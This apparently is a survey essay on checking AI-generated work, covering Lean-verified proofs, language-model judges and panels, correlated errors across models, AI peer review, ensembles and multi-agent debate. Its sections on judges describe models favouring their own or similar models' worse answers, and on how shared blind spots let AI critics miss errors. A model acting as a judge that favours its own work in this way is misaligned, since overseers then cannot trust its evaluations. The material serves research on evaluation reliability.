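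The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the code. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel both accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, but the kernels decided the outcome. It would be a serious weakness if Claude had decided it. Rubinstein also published the scripts so others can repeat the checks.

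Lean rules out errors of reasoning, provided that the checkers work, but it cannot establish that the formal statement matches what people meant. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

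OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 illustrates both points. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that came without Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected such an error in a formal proof. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

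The Riemann proof was well protected against this kind of mistake because neither Alpöge nor Claude had to choose the wording of the statement they were proving. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, more than a year before the proof existed, and specialists had vetted the version in Mathlib.

The company Axiom used its AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. If one model writes both the definitions and the proof, it can put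 the same misunderstanding into both, and Lean's kernel will accept the result.

A valid Lean proof may also be very hard for people to understand. Rubinstein began a readable account of the Riemann proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Two days after the release, the account was 265 pages long, and its central inequality still depended on 13 hypotheses that the account did not prove. Huang and Yang had their pipeline write in ordinary mathematical language so that people could follow and build on its proofs, but they then had to rely on a model to check them.

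## Language models as judges, alone and in panels

Developers often use a language model to judge work such as summaries and reviews of scientific papers, because expert graders are slow and expensive. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof must establish, but nobody can write such a statement for a good summary or a fair review.

### How a model grades answers

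The judge's prompt contains a question, one or two answers, and instructions for grading. The judge scores a single answer or marks it right or wrong, and picks the better of two. The order of the answers can affect the choice. In one of Kohli's tests, all nine judges leaned towards the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned against this.

Some prompts also include a reference answer, which makes grading much easier. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models to grade reviews of scientific papers, some of which contained planted errors. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they had a record of the planted error and only had to decide whether a review had caught it, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified.

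Developers use judges to rank models, to decide whether a pipeline's output is good enough, and to train models. In training, the model writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like that one.

A judge from the same family as the model it grades can cause problems in both evaluation and training. A family is a group of models from one developer, which usually share training data and methods. In evaluation, the judge may score models from its own family too highly. In training, another model can learn the judge's mistakes. If the judge has the rounding habit from the sales-tax example, it will prefer the answer of 12 cents to the correct 13, and training will strengthen the habit in the model being trained. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a related problem called preference leakage, in which the judge and the artificial text used for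 training come from overlapping sources.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A model acting as a judge can favour the answers of similar models as well as its own. According to Goel et al., both Liu et al. and Panickssery et al. showed in 2024 that models favour text they wrote themselves. Several popular leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking for this reason.

Judges may favour their own answers because they favour familiar text. A language model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability. If it also gives such text higher marks, it will favour its own answers without having to recognise them. *Who Judges Matters* found that judges from all four families it tested favoured their own family, and that much of the effect was related to the probability the judge assigned to the text. This explanation would also fit the finding by Khullar and colleagues that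 telling a model it had written a piece of work made little difference to its rating.

However, a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality and counts only the difference as bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) divides a judge's choices according to whether its own answer was really the better one. If a is the share of comparisons in which it was, the bias is

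(1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d).

Here u is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and d is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term measures unearned credit, and the second measures merit the judge failed to recognise.

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons. If it picks its own answer in 95% of those and in 30% of the rest, it chooses its own answer 57% + 12% = 69% of the time, and the bias is 69 − 60 = 9 percentage points. If it picked its own answer in only 80% of the cases where it was better, it would choose its own answer 48% + 12% = 60% of the time. The bias would be zero, but the judge would still choose its own worse answer in 12% of all comparisons. The paper therefore concentrates on u.

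Even u can exaggerate self-preference, since a judge may pick its own wrong answer only because the question is hard for it. A fairer test would also measure how often the judge accepts other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks where they could establish the better answer to separate deserved self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge favours its own worse answer. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, and much of the self-preference of capable models was deserved. Harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on questions that the judge itself got wrong. Stronger models made fewer errors, but favoured their own answers more strongly when they were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced harmful self-preference.

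A low average bias is therefore not very reassuring in a same-model pipeline, because the bias is concentrated on the worker's mistakes, which the judge is there to catch.

### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Leaving a judge out of a ranking does not remove all of its bias if it also favours models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once from a list of options and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and calculate the models' similarity using CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

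All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% right, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

Accuracy explains part of the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it receives, because an accurate judge will resemble accurate models and should give them high scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and generally weaker for larger judges.

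Goel and colleagues compare this to the way human interviewers favour candidates with similar knowledge and traits. A judge without an answer key can also give similar models higher scores without favouring them, because it will mark a wrong answer right if it makes the same mistake itself. The higher scores may therefore come from shared errors, a preference for familiar text, or both. The researchers say their experiment does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because they could not make a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

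Similarity also matters when one model labels another's training data. The researchers trained larger models on labels from small models that had been specially trained for the task, using 12 pairings and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' average of 79.2%.

The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. One likely reason is that a model learns little from labels it would have produced anyway. A model trained on its own labels would be the extreme case, but the experiment did not include one.

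Choosing a dissimilar judge may become harder as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. A larger survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), also found highly correlated errors among the most accurate models.

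### Nine judges and a hundred people

A developer who distrusts a single judge can use a panel of models from different families and take a majority vote. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For three of the four tests, 100 people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the labels are fixed. Each test had 1,000 questions.

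Kohli then calculated how accurate the panel would be if its members voted independently. For the first three tests, Kohli simulated independent votes using each judge's pattern of errors on questions where people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The prediction therefore allows for some questions being harder than others.

| Test | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent | Effective number of votes |
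|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three tests with human labels, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. It never clearly beat its best member, and on MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made it more accurate. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

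Agreement was also a weaker sign of correctness than it appeared. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. With independent votes, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs correct labels to find out which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average.

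Correlated votes can also make developers overestimate how certain a result is. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much information as 3.51 independent ones. If those judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, a margin of error that treats their 1,000 votes as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers show that this error can change the conclusion of a statistical test. They recommend treating each pair of answers, not each vote, as one observation.

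### Disputed labels and hard questions

Some of the answers counted as the panel's errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. On 51 MNLI questions, all nine judges were wrong. For 22 of these, no answer had a majority among people, and across all 51, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. They were equivalent to about two on RewardBench, where the labels do not come from counting human opinions.

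Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three tests with human labels. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer is defined as the one most people gave. If most people share a misconception, it is scored as correct, and any judge that avoids it is scored as wrong. A large enough human panel can therefore hardly ever be unanimously wrong on such a test, whereas a panel of models can.

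The judges' errors may also be correlated because some questions are hard for all of them. On MNLI, difficulty explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall when the questions were divided into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% when they were divided into ten. Across the three tests with human labels, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about models in general, but it estimates difficulty from the models' own results, which can hide a defect they all share.

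### Giving the votes different weights

If a panel contains good and bad judges, it seems wasteful to count their votes equally. With labelled questions, a developer can measure each judge's accuracy and weight its vote accordingly. Without labels, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. It first estimates the correct answers, uses them to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

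Both methods assume that the judges' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. When several judges make the same mistake, Dawid–Skene can overestimate their reliability because they agree. In Kohli's tests, the two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors, and on MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote. A third method, which used the measured correlations to choose the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

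Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that rules based on independence can keep failing however many judges a developer adds. They use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For a yes-or-no question whose true answer is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

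Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The number hⱼ describes how readily that judge votes yes. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together, and zero if neither vote affects the chance of the other. The second sum covers every pair of judges. Both h and W can depend on the true answer.

Bayes' rule then gives the log odds that the true answer is yes, where a and b are fixed numbers and c is a constant:

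c + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

Each bⱼₖ is the coupling when the answer is yes minus the coupling when it is no. If the couplings are the same in both cases, the last sum is zero and a weighted vote is the best rule, as long as the weights and threshold account for the correlations. If the couplings differ, the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence about the answer, and a weighted vote cannot use all of it.

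For example, suppose 100 judges vote on yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is yes half the time. When the answer is no, about 30 judges vote yes, and their votes are only weakly related. When the answer is yes, the judges tend to vote together: about 90 vote yes in 80% of these cases, and only about 10 do in the other 20%. Each judge is better than chance, voting yes 74% of the time when the answer is yes and 30% when it is no.

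A rule that assumes independence treats 10 yes votes as overwhelming evidence for no. It therefore gets the answer wrong whenever the group goes wrong, which is on 10% of all questions. Using 10,000 judges would not help, because the group would still go wrong as often. But when the answer is no, the count is usually about 30 and almost never as low as 10. A rule that answers yes when the count is near 10 or 90, and no when it is near 30, would make almost no errors.

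Real judges' votes may not show such a useful pattern. If about 10 judges also voted yes when the answer was no, no rule based on the count could separate the two cases.

On real data, though, allowing for dependence helped considerably. Balasubramanian and colleagues had ten models judge whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. They fitted the Ising model to the votes without using the correct labels.

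| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same couplings | Ising model, couplings depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The judges were nearly independent on bad summaries but strongly coupled on good ones, so in practice the couplings can depend on the true answer.

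These results suggest that better ways of combining votes can help more than Kohli concluded. Most of Kohli's attempts used methods that ignore dependence, and even the Ising model with the same couplings for both answers beat the ordinary weighted vote by 7 to 9 points. But the two studies used different tasks and judges, and Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method with other ways of voting, not with the best single judge.

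In Kohli's data, a rule that uses only the votes cannot separate the 29 unanimous wrong answers from the 290 unanimous right ones unless it treats some labels as less reliable than others.

In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The group used about 200 hours of human grading to estimate and correct the judges' biases, which reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel. A labelled set may also make weak judges worth keeping. Yanran Li's *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that a full panel can give better-calibrated probabilities than a panel of only its most accurate members.

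### Eight models reviewing conference papers

Most of the tests so far involve short questions with a fixed set of answers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied peer review, a longer and less clear-cut task. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. At these conferences, several reviewers first assess a paper separately, then the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair recommends whether to accept it. Wei and colleagues compared the models with the recorded human judgments at each stage.

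Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the reviewers' scores agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

Correlated errors would produce this kind of gap between the individual and group results. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. If their errors were no more correlated than people's, eight models that are each about as good as one person should judge about as well as eight people. Testing one model at a time would not have exposed the correlation.

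The later stages did not correct the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' scores moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human scores. In a separate test, nine models each acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This difference probably overstates the weakness of the AI reviews, because the real area chairs based their decisions partly on the human reviews. Models that read the same reviews are more likely to reach the same decisions.

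Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviews had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None both made the judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

Even with their reviews combined, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The main measure gives no credit for problems that only the models found, and human reviewers may differ from one another in the points they raise. The study measures agreement with people rather than whether a paper is sound. If all eight models correctly noticed a flaw that the human reviewers had overlooked, their lower scores would count as a shared error.

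In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models differed widely in strictness and skill when they reviewed 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When the researchers planted a flaw in each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. These differences are compatible with the finding that AI reviewers are alike, and they do not make the models' errors independent. A harsh reviewer and a lenient one can still rank papers in the same order and overlook the same flaw.

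AI reviewers may also reward text that resembles their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that AI reviewers agree excessively, both within and across papers, and that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from them. The reviewers may favour familiar text, but a rewrite can also make a paper clearer, which might deserve a higher score.

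Some researchers consider AI reviews good enough to replace human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of those measures was ChatGPT's assessment of reviews by Claude Opus, so the comparison depended on an AI judge whose reasoning may resemble the AI reviewer's. Former editors also chose which reviews they preferred, but Li doubts they had read the papers closely enough to assess the reviews' scientific depth.

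Evidence that does not rely on AI judges is mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know who had written the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. They also cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Both results are consistent with the findings of Wei and colleagues, because an AI review can be as good as a human review even though a second AI review adds much less than a second human review would.

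## Combining different models on purpose

The judge panels and AI reviewers came from several model families, but their errors still overlapped. So a builder who wants the critic to be a different model from the worker needs to know how different the available models are.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 349 models answered 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

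On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random wrong choices would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because question writers include wrong options that look right. Suppose 70% of the models that miss a question choose one tempting option, and 15% choose each of the other two. Two models choosing independently would then match 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the right one.

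On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. The analysis does not establish why accurate models match more often. They may have learned from similar text, or they may no longer make simple mistakes, so that their remaining errors are plausible wrong answers.

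Models with different brand names can also make nearly identical errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A pipeline with one as worker and the other as critic would behave almost as if a single model filled both roles.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants in unrelated ways, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When language models did the ranking, about 20% got none, even with 20 different models. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used each developer's latest model. Those models were more alike than models picked at random, but their accuracy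 outweighed the loss of variety.

### Allowing for difficult questions

Zinner analysed 395 models and 27,842 questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498, well above chance agreement. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation between models' failures was −0.018. This suggests that difficulty accounts for most of the overlap, but the two figures come from different measures, so the drop between them is not the exact share that difficulty explains.

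The adjustment uses item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. It estimates an ability s for each model, and a difficulty d and a sharpness a for each question. The probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − d))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3, so it is no surprise if two such models both fail. The analysis subtracts the predicted probability from each result and checks whether two models tend to do worse than predicted on the same questions.

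Zinner also grouped models by their pattern of failures and checked how well the groups matched the models' developers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the match scored 0.012 for 127 models from six developers. Zinner cautions that this does not make the developer irrelevant. Only about 4% of all possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. In a new test of ten models on the same 1,500 questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

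A larger problem is that estimating difficulty from the models' own results can hide a defect they all share. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied a similar adjustment to data from the same two leaderboards that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the estimated correlation among them rose as other companies' models were added to the analysis.

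Suppose ten models all have the rounding habit from the sales-tax example. If an analysis includes only these models, questions about half cents look nearly impossible, so difficulty seems to explain the joint failures. Adding ten models without the habit makes the questions look only moderately hard, and the first ten models' joint failures then count as dependence.

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough account of ability and difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failure, so an adjusted correlation near zero is weak evidence that different models will fail independently. When they allowed models to have two kinds of ability instead of one, the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed two clusters, which seemed to follow who had made the models more than which subjects they were good at. This seems to conflict with Zinner's result on vendors.

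Models that fail together because a task is hard do an operator as much damage as models that share a blind spot, and switching to another model of similar ability will not fix the problem. As with the obscure tax rule, the operator needs a stronger model or better information.

Where swapping models could help, how they generate text may be a better guide than their vendor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently two models generate text. Pairs that differed more tended to fail together less on all ten groups of tests, even after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The average association was modest, at −0.216.

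### When a weaker model improves the average

A different model is often also a worse one. For numerical predictions, an exact formula describes the trade-off, and it goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) states it for the average of several models' predictions:

error of the average = average error of the models − disagreement.

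The errors are squared distances from the true value. Disagreement is the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the group's average prediction. Suppose the true value is 100 and the better model predicts 104, for a squared error of 16. The weaker model is off by 6, so it predicts either 94 or 106.

| Weaker model predicts | Average prediction | Average error of the two | Disagreement | Error of the average |
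|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 99 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 106 | 105 | 26 | 1 | 25 |

The weaker model is equally inaccurate in both rows. Adding it cuts the error from 16 to 1 when its mistake is in the opposite direction, and raises the error to 25 when its mistake is in the same direction.

Over many predictions, the benefit of averaging two models' outputs depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose neither model tends to be too high or too low, and both get equal weight. If their errors are uncorrelated, adding the second model helps as long as its typical error is less than 73% larger than the first model's. The limit falls to 30% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 5% with a correlation of 0.9. Giving the better model more weight relaxes these limits, but the builder then needs labelled data to choose the weights.

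*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) notes that the formula applies only to squared error. The formula does not cover a vote on whether to accept a program, where disagreement can mean that weak models outvote a strong one. For example, if a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two models that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, even if all three make independent errors. With two partners that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time.

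### Mixing models or sampling the best one

Language models can also combine written answers, which can't be averaged like numbers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges several models in layers. Each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers with reference answers, a mixture of open models won 65.1% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

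In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method benefits from using different models. They kept the structure but drew all six first-layer answers from the strongest model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and called this Self-MoA. It won 65.7% of comparisons, against 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of six models. On their own, the six models had won between 25% and 53%, so the mixture replaced some of the strongest model's drafts with much weaker ones.

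The size of the advantage depends on the comparison, since Wang and colleagues had reported 65.1% for their own mixture. Self-MoA was also not a same-model pipeline in this test, because WizardLM wrote the drafts and Qwen1.5-110B combined them.

Li and colleagues then used three small models, one specialising in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. On each subject, six drafts from its specialist gave better results than any of 13 mixtures. Choosing the specialist requires knowing the subject in advance. When questions from all three subjects arrived unlabelled, the best mixture scored 60.0%, slightly above the 59.7% for six drafts from the best all-round model.

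They measured the trade-off by relating the final score to the drafts' variety and average accuracy. Both helped, but accuracy helped more. On the code test, one standard deviation more accuracy added 4.5 percentage points, and one standard deviation more variety added 1.4. On the general knowledge test, the gains were closer, at 2.6 and 1.8 points.

Mixing has its best chance when the models are about equally good. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on the general knowledge test. Qwen combined six drafts in three different arrangements:

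| Drafts | Score |
|---|---|
| Six from Qwen | 69.0% |
| Three from each | 70.7% |
| Six from Llama | 71.3% |

Li and colleagues count the last row as a win for sampling one model, but that pipeline used two models, since Llama wrote the drafts and Qwen combined them. The only pipeline in the table that used one model for both roles came last. Llama did not combine its own drafts in this test, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of using two models from the benefit of having Llama's drafts.

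Another test started with 30 combined answers from Qwen. Adding Llama's answers raised accuracy by about 2%. Adding answers from a model that scored 5% lower than Qwen lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%.

### Voting and routing among the models of 2026

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 455 possible groups of three from fifteen models, a simple majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of tests. Many groups included a cheap model, so the weaker members often outvoted the strongest.

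The result reversed when Chen combined only models of similar accuracy. Three answers from different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, with a range of 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. The correlation between errors was 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the samples from one model. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

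Another way to use several models is routing, where the system sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the best model scored 85%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 97% of questions, so a perfect router would gain 12 points. Chen tested four real routers on the easier mix, and even the best gained little, scoring 90.6% compared with 90.1% for always using the strongest model. When GPT-5 mini acted as the router, it chose the strongest model every time.

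No vote or router can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong, because it can only return one of their answers. Chen first reported that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500. A correction on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), traced all 17 apparent failures to evaluation errors. One was a truncated answer and the others were grading defects, such as a reference answer that no response could match.

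After the correction, each of those problems had a right answer from at least one model. This partly reflects the size of the pool, since at least one of 67 models is likely to get a question right, sometimes by luck. But it also means the right answer is usually available. As with repeated samples from one model, the hard part is recognising it, and an external check would help more than another vote.

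### Debate among copies and among different models

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), the method dates from 2023, when researchers reported that it improved GPT-3.5's arithmetic, reasoning and biographies. The gains are hard to interpret because a debate uses far more computation than a single answer.

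Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of systems in which agents communicate. Of 123 comparisons where such a system had beaten a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated sampling. One of the studies covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. Debate among the same agents lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

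The cost grows quickly because every agent reads what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds, and the answer makes up a share r of the text in one ordinary sample, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples. Five agents debating for two rounds, with r = 0.5, use as much as 20 samples.

Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve, while agents that start at 80% lose 2 percentage points in the first round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents have the same information, their messages cannot add any, so discussion can only help them make better use of what they have.

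A different model could improve the odds by offering an argument that copies of the first model would rarely produce. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* says that using different models is the most consistently reported reason debate helps. But in two sets of tests in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among three different small models scored no better than debates among copies of the best one. In the first set, the mixed group scored 72.9, while the copies scored between 63.6 and 72.9, depending on the model. In the second, the mixed group scored 61.9, and the copies scored between 29.3 and 62.6.

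The mixed groups did about as well as the best model's copies and much better than the worst model's. That would help a builder who doesn't know which model is best for the task, but not one who does. Mixing can also limit the harm from a bad participant. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), where one agent in the group was malicious, replacing one of the honest copies with an honest model from another family improved results in every setting.

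Debate also removes some of the variety gained by combining different models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gave creative tasks to five models from different families. Compared with a vote, debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 on one set of tasks but lowered the variety of ideas from 3.41 to 3.29. On a second set, quality rose from 78.8 to 84.1 and variety fell from 2.89 to 2.63. Losing variety matters less when the models are converging on a better answer, but their final agreement does not independently confirm that answer.

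### Changing the model in one role

A planner, a worker and a critic do different jobs, unlike the models in a vote or debate. Barrak tested eight ways of assigning GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to three roles. The tests contained 263 exam, 127 programming and 283 logic questions, all multiple-choice. The table gives results for the version of the pipeline with structured handoffs.

| Planner, executor and critic | Exams | Programming | Logic |
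|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in every role | 77.2% | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Claude in every role | 89.7% | 97.6% | 79.5% |
| Gemini in every role | 93.5% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 92.4% | 99.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 90.9% | 99.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini alone, without a pipeline | 92.4% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

Using the best model in every role gave the best result or tied for best. The one possible exception is a pipeline with Gemini as planner and executor and GPT-4o as critic. The paper gives two different logic scores for this pipeline, 82.3% and 85.5%.

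Barrak recommends the fourth arrangement, with Gemini planning, Claude executing and GPT-4o criticising. This choice is based partly on how often each model repaired errors in each role. For example, GPT-4o corrected wrong answers more often as a critic than Gemini did. But those rates depend on which models came earlier, because a critic that follows an accurate executor has few errors to repair. The recommended mix never beat a pipeline with Gemini in every role, though it cost less.

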